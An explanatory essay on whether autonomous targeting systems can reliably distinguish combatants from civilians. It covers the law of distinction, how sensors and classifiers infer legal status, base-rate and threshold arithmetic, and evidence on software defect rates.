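# Can a machine targeting system reliably tell combatants from civilians?

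## What does a targeting system have to tell apart, and how does it try?

A targeting system is a combination of sensors, software and databases that finds, classifies or proposes targets for attack. Often an officer reviews its output and approves each strike. In other cases the system is part of a weapon that attacks without human approval. Simple systems, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters and defences that shoot down incoming missiles, have selected their own targets for decades. Machine learning and cheap drones have made it practical to search for individual people as well, and most of the dispute is about targeting people.

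Lundgren and Wood note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that diplomats have discussed weapons of this type in Geneva for more than a decade, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. A coalition of human rights organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to press for a ban. Opponents have several objections, some about dignity or responsibility. According to Trabucco and Heller in *Beyond the Ban*, the most common is the legal objection that a machine cannot comply with the basic rules of war. The most important of those rules is the duty to tell fighters from civilians.

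### Who counts as a lawful target

Lawyers call that duty the rule of distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The full text is in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but both accept distinction as binding customary law.

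Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. The armed forces include any organised group or unit under a command that answers to that party. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is not a member of the armed forces, and it lists no occupations or visible signs that identify one. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

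Civilians can lose their protection. Under Article 51 they keep it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty leaves "direct part" undefined, and the usual starting point is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance from 2009 that followed several years of expert meetings and does not bind states. On this reading an act counts only if it passes three tests together:

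- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The harm follows in one causal step, either from the act or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict against another.

Civilians who drive ammunition to a firing position at the front are almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but those who drive it from the factory to a port are not. Planting a roadside bomb also counts as direct participation, while buying its parts does not. The ICRC considers people who assemble the bomb in a workshop protected from attack too, though its experts disagreed about this.

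In civil wars and insurgencies, one side usually has no regular army, and its fighters may have no uniforms or membership cards. The ICRC counts people as members of an armed group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in preparing, commanding or carrying out hostile acts. They are lawful targets for as long as they hold that role, whatever they are doing. The group's recruiters, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers generally remain civilians.

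A lawful target becomes protected once hors de combat, or "out of the fight". Article 41 of the Protocol covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that the person does not attempt a hostile act or try to escape. The protection also applies if the attacker did not recognise that the person was hors de combat but should have in the circumstances. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Lawyers disagree about how much certainty these rules require of a weapon.

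### Four cases

A soldier in uniform is the easy case, because membership in the armed forces makes a regular soldier a lawful target whether he is a cook or a rifleman. His appearance is good evidence of membership, since combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. But an army doctor, who is protected, may wear the same uniform with an emblem added, and a soldier with his hands up is also protected. Camouflage is a lawful ruse, so a soldier may make himself hard to recognise as long as he does not pose as a civilian.

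A farmer with a rifle is much harder to classify. He may carry it to protect himself from thieves. He may be using it against soldiers who have come to loot his house, and the ICRC does not count self-defence against such unlawful violence as participation in hostilities. He may be on his way to an ambush, in which case he is a lawful target on the way there, during the attack and on the way back, and regains his protection once he puts the rifle away and returns to other work. The ICRC calls this the "revolving door" of civilian protection and defends it because a civilian's past conduct does not reliably predict what he will do next. Or he may have a continuous combat function in an armed group, in which case he remains a lawful target even while farming. This stricter rule exists so that a group's fighters cannot regain protection whenever they go back to their farms, while the soldiers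 they fight can be targeted at any time.

The same photograph could show that farmer in any of these cases. The Protocol lets the staff of a civilian medical unit carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a gun is weak evidence by itself. The British non-profit Article 36, which campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, argued in a 2019 policy note that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

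An unarmed lookout who watches a road for an ambush party and phones them when a convoy appears is taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC is firm that this holds even if he is one of several lookouts and the ambush would have worked without him. Its experts also discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, so that she could indicate their position to the attackers. A man who stands in the same place as the lookout and phones his brother to complain about the convoy is a civilian, and he differs from the lookout in what he says and what his listener does with it.

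The ICRC considers intent only in the sense of an act's objective purpose, which an observer has to infer from verifiable circumstances. It excludes private motives because almost all its experts thought that nobody could establish them reliably in a split-second decision. A lookout who acts under threat may therefore lose protection just as a willing one does, while a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in his van remains protected.

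A wounded fighter stops being a lawful target if the wound leaves him unable to defend himself, and becomes one again if he reaches for his weapon. An identification that was correct when a drone first found him can therefore be wrong by the time a missile arrives. Seen from above, a soldier lying still may be unconscious, asleep or taking aim, and of these the law protects only the unconscious one. Moving away from the fighting does not protect him, because the ICRC treats a return from an attack as a military withdrawal rather than a surrender.

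### From sensor to decision

Software converts measurements into labels in steps, because it has no direct access to these categories. According to Article 36, an autonomous weapon's sensors acquire data, its algorithms classify the data using target profiles encoded in advance, and its actuators apply force. Dividing this process into more stages makes it easier to see where a mistake can enter, although real systems merge or reorder some stages.

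| Stage | Takes in | Puts out | What does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, heat, radar echoes, radio signals | Images or signal records with a time and a position | Hardware and hand-written code |
| Detection | An image or a run of video | A box around part of the image, the label "a person", a score | Trained model |
| Classification | The contents of the box, usually over several seconds | "An armed person", with a score | Trained model |
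| Identification | That label plus location, insignia, phone signals, past movements | "A member of that force", with a score | Stored data, trained models and hand-written matching rules |
| Checks | Position and proposed identity | "Clear", or a conflict with a stored entry | Hand-written code and stored lists |
| Decision | The results so far | No action, a proposal to a person, or an attack | Hand-written rules, a person, or both |

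Hand-written code is instructions that a programmer wrote and can read. A trained model is a large collection of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, typically until the model's outputs matched the labels people had given example images. Stored data are maps, lists and records that someone entered or collected earlier.

Suppose a drone's camera is pointing at the farmer at the edge of his field. The camera turns light into a grid of pixel values. Hand-written code steadies the picture, stamps it with the time, and uses the drone's position and the camera's angle to calculate which spot on the ground it shows. A detection model then returns a box around a small patch of pixels, with the label "a person" and a score of, say, 0.94. The code discards every box that scores below a cut-off somebody has chosen. Tracking software links the remaining boxes from frame to frame so that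 later stages can treat them as one moving person. Next, a classification model returns the label "an armed person" with a score of 0.81. That score rests on something like a long, thin shape near the man's hands, which could be a hoe.

The labels so far describe visible things, which a closer photograph could confirm or refute. Identifying a man as "a member of that force" is a claim about an organisation and his role in it, so the system needs other evidence. For example, the armed group operates in this valley, the phone in his pocket has often been near phones on a list, and he went to a certain house twice last week. Article 36 uses the term "proxy indicators" for the contours, features and gestures that stand in for a human being in sensor data. At this stage the proxies have to stand in for a legal status, which is considerably harder to infer than the presence of a person.

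The next checks are ordinary database lookups. Software compares the coordinates with the known positions of friendly troops and with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites that the force must not attack. Computers do this quickly and without tiring, but the list may be incomplete. If a clinic opened last month and nobody added it to the list, the check returns "clear". Finally, the system applies decision rules, such as requiring a high enough score and a commander's authorisation for this type of target in this area.

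Trabucco and Heller similarly break two encounters down into the judgements an attacker, human or machine, must make. In the first, a civilian truck full of building supplies is parked where enemy forces operate. The attacker must establish that the object is a vehicle, that the vehicle is a truck, that the truck is civilian, and that it holds building supplies for civilian use and not ammunition. In the second, village women are cutting grass with metal sickles in a place where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise that their clothes are ordinary, avoid mistaking anything they wear for an armed group's distinctive sign, see that they are cutting grass and not digging fighting positions, and tell sickles from rifles.

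The steps in the sickle case mostly involve recognising things. They are enough to leave the women alone, because people are presumed to be civilians when the sensors leave doubt, but they would not be enough to justify an attack. Even if the objects were rifles, that would only be "suggestive" of direct participation, according to Trabucco and Heller. A chain of recognition tasks is thus better suited to ruling out an attack than to justifying one, and a system that searches for targets has to be able to justify attacks.

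The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Trabucco and Heller quote as a leading pessimist, gave three reasons why machines would fail to tell combatants from civilians. Their sensors could detect that something was a human but not much else; the law had no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code; and machines lacked the common-sense understanding of a battlefield that the task requires. The objection about sensors is weaker now, since current models can label clothing, postures and many weapons in a clear image. The objection about definitions still has force, because Article 50 defines civilians only by what they are not. Training a model on examples removes the need for a written definition, but somebody must then know the true status of the people in the examples.

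### Objects and people

The task is easier when the target is an object rather than a person. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A tank contributes by its nature, so recognising it as an enemy tank settles most of the legal question. A military radar can be identified by its transmissions. Lundgren and Wood observe that systems used against equipment can often rely on very distinct markers of this kind, and that machine methods are generally more reliable for identifying platforms, such as vehicles and aircraft, than for assessing people.

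Many objects, such as a house, a school or a truck carrying building supplies, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. Under the Protocol's second presumption, if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. An attack on a military objective can also kill civilians. A civilian driving an ammunition truck far from the front is not a lawful target, although the truck is, so the attacker must weigh the driver's probable death against the military advantage. A program's accuracy at finding tanks is therefore little evidence of how well it would tell combatants from civilians in a village.

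### Proposing and attacking

The same recognition software can inform people or guide a weapon. Some military AI only describes a situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for commanders and recommends nothing. Other systems, such as the American military's Maven, propose targets and leave the attack to people. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The ICRC and many others broadly share this definition. Lundgren and Wood report that the United Nations expert group in Geneva agreed on a similar one for lethal systems in 2026. These definitions are broad enough to include landmines.

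Militaries often divide an attack into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood stress that a machine may run any of these alone, and that it matters which one. They worry far less about a machine that follows a vehicle a person has already identified than about one that finds the target and then hands it to a person to track. A system that only proposes targets can still determine who dies if the people who receive its proposals have no other source of information.

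Three phrases describe the human role:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack before it happens.
- **On the loop:** the system attacks by itself, and a person can stop attacks under way.
- **Out of the loop:** a person can do neither in time.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous. Drawing on earlier work, Hepworth and colleagues say that meaningful control requires the operator to have training, clear and reliable information, a working means of intervention, and enough time to understand the situation and act. An operator with only two seconds to abort is out of the loop for most purposes, even if the manual says otherwise.

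### The argument against machine targeting

The critics' case about error rests on three premises.

1. Identification is approximate. Software infers a person's status from partial signs, so it will class some protected people as lawful targets.
2. Large programs have bugs, and some of those bugs will produce wrong targets.
3. A person in the same position would do better.

The conclusion is that machines will kill civilians whom a soldier would have spared.

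In *Who's to Blame (Part 3)*, Scherer (2016) argues that it would be hard to program a weapon to pick up the clues from which a soldier might infer that there are civilians in a house, such as a well-kept children's bicycle or the smell of recently cooked food. Some people are also hard to classify, such as a spotter, someone carrying ammunition from a depot to the fighters' posts, or a mechanic repairing an enemy jeep. Because humans often disagree about where the line falls, Scherer doubts that anyone could agree on a framework for a machine to apply. He concedes that humans also have great difficulty with these cases and sometimes break the law on purpose. His remaining objection is that a court can punish a human, which is about accountability and would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

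That concession shows how much the argument depends on comparing machines with people. Approximation and bugs alone imply only that a machine will sometimes be wrong, and human judgement is approximate too. The premise about bugs is also incomplete, since a bug may never affect which target the program selects. Trabucco and Heller point out that the legal case for a ban usually assumes human soldiers are reliable, which they consider an empirical question that nobody has studied systematically. Ron Arkin, a roboticist and one of the optimists, expects machines to outperform people eventually, partly because a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and can keep gathering information at the risk of its own destruction.

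Critics do not need the third premise if they hold that the law sets a fixed standard that a weapon must meet however badly soldiers perform. Otherwise they have to specify which people they are comparing the machine with, because it might do better than some and worse than others. The comparison could be with a frightened infantryman at a checkpoint, a drone crew with an hour of video, or an officer with thirty seconds to approve a machine's proposal.

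## Why is identifying a target always an approximation?

A person's legal status depends on role, conduct and purpose, and no sensor measures any of those. A targeting system has to infer status from signs it can measure, such as a uniform or a rifle-shaped object. Some fighters lack these signs and some civilians show them, so the inference will sometimes be wrong even when every instrument works perfectly.

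Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. Its software checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and the weapon dives at the source if it finds no match. The Harpy cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or stands on the roof of a school, because the signal carries no information about the building. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective even on a school roof, though a separate rule forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians, including the children below, is excessive. But a weapon that attacked every radar missing from a list of friendly ones could also destroy a civilian weather radar.

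Heat and height can serve as stand-ins too. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, describes the BLU-108, an American munition that releases four small warheads above the ground. Each has an infrared sensor that detects hot objects and a laser that measures their profile. Heat and profile are good signs of a military vehicle over a column of tanks, but over a town the same warheads would destroy buses, cars and lorries. The person who decides where to drop the munition has to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, because the sensors cannot. According to a Just Security article on bias in military AI, infrared images also carry no data on colour, which could be what separates a civilian object from a military one.

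### Sharkey's argument and its date

Sharkey developed his three objections, about sensing, definitions and common sense, between about 2007 and 2012, just before neural networks transformed image recognition. On sensing, he wrote that laboratory systems could recognise still faces but not people moving in real time, and that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. He conceded that clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, might make the problem no worse than in ordinary bombardment, but militaries wanted robots to fight insurgents, who wear neither.

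His point about definitions starts from how programmers worked at the time. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in full. A programmer could write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless until the program has a test for whether someone is a civilian, and the treaties do not supply one.

Sharkey argued that even with good sensors and a definition of a civilian, a robot would lack a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people intend and predict what they will do. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The rifles make the children look like a threat when they aren't. But insurgents with a continuous combat function in an armed group remain lawful targets even at a funeral, so the objection to shooting them is moral and doesn't depend on mistaken identity.

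Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from the former American soldier Paul Scharre. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. An observer who did not know about the radio would have seen only a child herding goats. The soldiers did not shoot her, although a machine programmed to attack lawful targets might have.

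In 2012 Sharkey expected that within fifty years machines would achieve, at most, some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he allowed that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. Much of this is now out of date. Models trained on large amounts of text and images can label people and weapons, can often describe what the people in a photograph are probably doing, and would recognise many burials. They do this without the exhaustive hand-written rules that gave rise to the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying which facts matter in a given situation.

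Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, separates the ability to observe and recognise things from the ability to make judgements based on situational awareness. Progress has been clearest in observation and recognition. But the part of Sharkey's argument that has held up best concerns evidence, and it would apply even to a machine with excellent judgement, because reasoning about a signal cannot reveal the school if the signal contains no information about it.

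### What better vision could and could not fix

Sharper images and better models would prevent many mistakes, such as taking a farmer's hoe for a weapon or missing a soldier's raised arms or the red cross on a vehicle. But some visible signs are hard to define. The Uehiro Centre's *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!*, an early reply to Sharkey from Oxford, points out that a flag of truce might be a T-shirt, a handkerchief or a muddy cloth. If a robot accepted anything pale as a flag, its enemies could wear pale clothes to avoid attack, but a stricter robot would shoot people who were surrendering.

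In other cases, even a perfect picture would not show whether someone is a combatant. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the examples of an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may belong to the group or may carry a weapon because the area is lawless, and of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be about to plant a bomb. Suppose soldiers have watched 100 men dig beside a road, and 30 were planting bombs while 70 were clearing drains, but all looked exactly alike from the air. Even with sharper images, the best possible model could only estimate a 30% chance that each man was planting a bomb.

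Different evidence can make an identification more certain. If a second camera had filmed a man taking an artillery shell out of his van, the probability that he was a combatant would rise sharply, and an intercepted phone call might settle the question. The limit on certainty therefore depends on what evidence a force can collect, and it changes as collection improves and as the enemy adapts. Schmitt and Schauss observe that weaker armed groups have learned to blend in with civilians because doing so complicates targeting. If a system relies on a visible sign that someone is a combatant, fighters have a reason to hide that sign.

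### The problem of ground truth

Training a model requires examples with correct labels, which researchers call ground truth. Anyone can check the label "truck" by looking at the picture, but whoever assigns the label "member of that armed group" needs some other source of knowledge.

The available sources of training labels are all poor. Analysts can label old drone footage, but a model trained on their labels learns to reproduce their guesses. A military can film actors whose roles are known, but they may not dress or move like real insurgents and villagers. Investigators sometimes identify the people killed in a strike, but they have much less reason to investigate people a drone watched and left alone.

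Lists of suspects can be worse than guesses. Sharkey recalls Operation Phoenix, an American assassination programme of the Vietnam War. Investigators later found that South Vietnamese officials had added many of the thousands of names on its list for personal reasons, such as erasing gambling debts or settling family quarrels. A model trained on that list would have learned, in part, to pick out people the officials owed money to or had quarrelled with.

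Lawyers also disagree about the right label. The ICRC would label an armed group's recruiter a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss side with the states and commentators who think that any member of an organised armed group may be attacked, apart from medical and religious staff. So two militaries could agree on every fact about the recruiter and still train their models to label the recruiter differently.

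Wrong labels spoil testing as well as training. Suppose a test set contains 500 fighters and 9,500 civilians, and analysts mistakenly label 2% of the civilians as fighters. The 690 people labelled as fighters would then include 190 civilians. A model that matched the analysts perfectly would score 100% on the test, yet more than a quarter of the people it flagged would be civilians. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) concludes that data problems make some failures of autonomous systems inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

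### The arithmetic of error

Even if the labels were perfect, a classifier that is usually right could be wrong about most of the people it flags. Three measures explain how:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of lawful targets that the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of protected people that it leaves unflagged.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who really are lawful targets.

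Suppose a system observes 10,000 people, of whom 500 are fighters and lawful targets and 9,500 are civilians. If it classifies 95% of each group correctly, it flags 475 fighters. It also flags 5% of the civilians, which is another 475 people. Half of the people it flags are therefore civilians.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
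|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 500 | 95% | 99% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 500 | 95% | 99.9% | 475 | about 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The cause is the low base rate of fighters. With 500 fighters among 10,000 people, there are 19 civilians for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians produces as many flags as a high success rate among fighters. If only 100 of the 10,000 were fighters, the same classifier would flag about five civilians for every fighter. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this problem. With 500 fighters, the classifier classifies 95% of people correctly, but so does a program that never flags anyone.

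Statisticians often write the same calculation in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the system flags a fighter than a civilian. For the basic classifier it is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds that a person is a fighter were 1 to 19 before the flag, so the flag raises them to even. Perfect sensitivity would increase the ratio only from 19 to 20, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 95, so the error rate on civilians matters much more here than the error rate on fighters. An engineer can usually raise specificity by requiring a higher score before the system flags anyone, but the system will then miss more fighters.

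A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. An independent second test with a likelihood ratio of 19 would leave about 451 fighters and 24 civilians flagged, a precision of 95%. Real checks are seldom close to independent. If the first test flags a civilian because his hoe looks like a rifle, a second test that uses the same image will probably flag him too, and the remaining errors will fall mostly on farmers, guards and others who resemble fighters.

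Precision also depends on where the system searches. At a camp where 500 of 1,000 people are fighters, the basic classifier would flag 475 fighters and only 25 civilians. Commanders raise the base rate when they use other intelligence to choose the area, as they must with the BLU-108. Precision is therefore lowest when a system scans a whole population. In most wars, though, nobody knows the true base rate, and a commander who overestimates it will trust the flags too much.

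### How sure is sure enough?

A flag that is right half the time would be good enough for deciding where to point a camera. To see what an attack would require, let p be the probability that a person is a lawful target. Let B be the benefit of attacking a lawful target and H the harm of attacking a protected person, each compared with holding fire. An attack brings B with probability p and H with probability 1 − p, so its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm when

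p × B > (1 − p) × H

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (H + B) > H. The rule is therefore to attack only if

p > H / (H + B)

If H and B are equal, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly killing a civilian is nine times as bad as rightly killing a fighter is good, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. In the example with 500 fighters, the classifier with 99.9% specificity would meet the 90% threshold but not the 99% one, which requires a specificity of about 99.95%.

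Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the rule for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same expression rearranged. The rule applies when no further diagnostic information is available. But an attacker can often get more information by continuing to watch, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so passing the threshold does not by itself excuse an early strike.

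Schmitt and Schauss reach the same comparison for targeting in different notation. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, and require the result to exceed the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. They split the probability of success into the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the strike kills the target, and the strength of the link between the death and the effect the attacker wants. The chance that the strike kills the target is about the same whether that person is a civilian or a fighter, so it cancels out and leaves the rule above, with B reduced if the death would achieve little. For example, if a group could replace its commander within a day, killing him would be worth less and the attacker would need to be surer of his identity.

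They warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can put exact numbers on these values. But someone still has to choose a cut-off score for the program. A cut-off of 0.95 gives a wrongful killing 19 times the weight of a rightful one, even if the person who chose it didn't think of it that way. That ratio holds only if the scores are true probabilities, and a model's confidence scores can be badly wrong.

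The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, so holding fire is the default unless evidence overturns that presumption. States disagree about how much evidence that takes. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* reports that the Netherlands gives people the benefit of "any uncertainty", which would put the threshold close to 100%. Britain and France require "substantial doubt" before the presumption applies, and add that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The ICRC's position is closest to the formula because it lets the required certainty vary with the harm and the military value at stake.

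The US Department of Defense rejected a presumption of civilian status in its 2015 manual and adopted one in 2023. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object that the new wording goes beyond the treaty, which applies the presumption only in cases of doubt. That difference matters for soldiers facing a uniformed enemy, but much less for a system scanning a town, where so few people are combatants that nearly everyone's status is in doubt.

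Pure balancing can permit killing someone who is probably a civilian. If B were four times H, say because the suspect might be about to blow up a market, the threshold would fall to 20%. Haque (2012) rejects pure balancing for this reason in *Killing in the Fog of War*. He would forbid an attack unless the soldier reasonably believes that the person is a combatant, and would vary the required certainty only above that minimum. He also considers killing a civilian worse than failing to prevent a death, which raises H relative to B.

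*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) argues in reply that the floor should be a preponderance of the evidence, roughly "more likely than not", and that giving extra weight to killings above the floor counts the same consideration twice. *In Dubious Battle*, a paper on the ethics of killing under uncertainty, rejects fixed thresholds in favour of a broader decision theory. A floor fits the presumption of civilian status better, since it is hard to see how an attacker could consider someone a civilian, as Article 50 requires, while deliberately killing him because he might not be one.

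### People infer too

The same arithmetic applies to human judgement. A sentry who correctly classified 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians among the same 10,000 people would also be wrong about half of those he identified as fighters. He also has to infer people's roles and intentions from their clothing, their behaviour and what others have told him.

In September 2015 an American-led coalition bombed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, killing four people. Just Security recounts that the coalition had 95 minutes of drone footage, taken over three days, of unarmed men opening and closing a gate for cars. In its report, the coalition treated this as "access control" at an Islamic State building rather than domestic activity, and said the lack of visible weapons was unsurprising because the group concealed them. But men open gates at both family homes and headquarters, so the footage was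 about as likely in either case and should barely have changed anyone's estimate. People made this inference, but it had the same weakness that critics attribute to software.

Defenders of autonomous weapons build on this point. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critiques based on machines' lack of human understanding. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand what the rule of distinction requires.

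Critics can reply that machine inference differs from human inference in important ways. Human Rights Watch objects in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that AI systems are opaque, and that militaries use them at a speed and scale that can make real precautions impossible. Devitt notes that a fault in one machine could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies, and therefore expects people to demand much greater competence from machines. These objections concern how machines err and how militaries use them, and they would need support from evidence about actual error rates, including those of soldiers. The fact that identification is approximate doesn't provide that evidence, because soldiers' identifications are approximate too.

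## Do large programs have more bugs, and do bugs cause wrong targets?

A targeting system can recognise everything in an image correctly and still attack the wrong place if a programmer has made a mistake, called a bug or defect, in the code that calculates positions or checks the no-strike list. A program large enough to run a weapon probably contains thousands of bugs, as critics expect, but the number of bugs is a poor predictor of how often the program will pick a wrong target.

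### How many bugs to expect

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, takes two error rates from a programming handbook by Steve McConnell. The software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. Scharre's example of a very large military program is the F-35 fighter's software, which has over 20 million lines. The table applies both rates to the F-35's software, the Space Shuttle's software and an imaginary program of 200,000 lines that only finds and checks targets.

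| Program | Lines of code | Errors at the average rate | Errors at the rigorous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | 20,000,000 | 300,000–1,000,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| Space Shuttle | 500,000 | 7,500–25,000 | 50–250 |
| Imaginary targeting program | 200,000 | 3,000–10,000 | 20–100 |

Even at the best rate, a program as large as the F-35's would contain 2,000 errors, which supports Scharre's conclusion that some errors are inevitable in systems with millions of lines of code.

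These figures are rough because a line of one programming language can do far more than a line of another, and companies count errors differently. Fenton and Neil (1999) complain in *Software metrics* that many companies did not even separate defects found during development from those that appeared in use.

Most of a fighter's code also has nothing to do with choosing targets. A bug in the code that draws the fuel gauge could endanger the pilot, but it is unlikely to make the aircraft attack the wrong target. However, a bug in one part of a program can sometimes affect other parts. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Tests had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

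### Are large programs worse per line?

If defect density stays the same, a program with twice as many lines has twice as many defects. The evidence is weak for the stronger claim that large programs also have more defects per line because they are harder to understand.

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) examined two releases of an Ericsson telephone switching system in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*. One release had 140 modules, or separate units of code, and 1,669 recorded faults. The other had 246 modules and 3,646 faults. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a summary by the researchers, about 20% of the modules contained 60% of the faults that testers found before release, and operational faults were even more concentrated. Those modules were not simply the largest. Fenton and Neil report that a module's length predicted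 its number of faults reasonably well, but predicted its faults per line very poorly. Measures of complexity, such as the number of branching paths through the code, did little better because they mostly tracked length.

Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of another Ericsson product, containing more than 18,000 faults in total. Faults again clustered in a minority of modules, and a module's size again did not usefully predict whether it would be one of them. Fault densities were of the same order of magnitude across releases and studies. All of these systems came from the telecommunications industry, so the results may not carry over to weapons.

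Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, concluded that medium-sized components are proportionately more reliable than small or large ones. Pipitone (2009), in *Paper*, a short online summary, explains that Hatton found the number of faults growing with the logarithm of a component's size, quickly at first and then more slowly, which gives small components a higher fault density. Hatton's explanation drew on the psychologist George Miller's observation that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory.

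El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, object that small components have a high fault density only because the number of faults is divided by length. If components have three faults on average, whatever their length, a 100-line component has 30 faults per 1,000 lines and a 1,000-line component has three. The small component looks ten times worse, although length had no effect on the number of faults. El-Emam and colleagues also looked for a size above which the number of faults rises sharply. They found none in three commercial systems, where the number of faults simply rose with size.

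This dispute is about the size of components, and El-Emam and colleagues point out that even the theory they reject does not claim that there is a best size for a whole program. A program of 20 million lines could consist of 100,000 components of 200 lines each. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, wrote that nobody had established a useful relationship between measures of complexity and a system's dependability. The critics can therefore safely say that more code means more bugs in total, but they have less support for saying that larger programs have more bugs per line. The care that goes into the code also seems to matter a great deal. In the rates Scharre quotes, rigorously tested programs had at most one-thirtieth as many errors per line as average ones.

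### Defects and failures

A defect causes no failure until the program receives an input that triggers it. For example, code that mishandles coordinates south of the equator will never cause a failure in a war in Europe. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), a post on a blog about software engineering data, notes a lack of published evidence that the number of faults users experience depends on the input, and provides some from an experiment in which AI coding agents wrote many versions of the same program.

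Suppose a program has n defects, and let p₁ be the probability that a typical case triggers defect 1, p₂ the probability for defect 2, and so on. As long as these probabilities are small, the probability q that the program fails on a given case is roughly their sum:

q ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If each case has probability q of making a program fail, the program runs for an average of 1/q cases before its first failure. With 10,000 defects that each affect one case in a billion, q is 1 in 100,000. A program with a single defect that affects one case in 1,000 would fail 100 times as often. So a count of defects is useful only if we also know roughly how often each one causes a failure.

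Edward Adams of IBM studied the failure histories of nine large IBM products in 1984 and found, as Fenton and Neil report, that a small proportion of the defects caused most of the failures. About 0.3% of the defects accounted for roughly 90% of the time that the systems were out of action. Adams estimated that about a third of the defects were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. He concluded that most of the benefit of fixing bugs in advance came from removing the few that caused frequent failures, which tended to show up early, and that customers could usually leave the rest until they caused trouble. That is reasonable advice for an office computer, but a bug left in a weapon may kill somebody before it is fixed.

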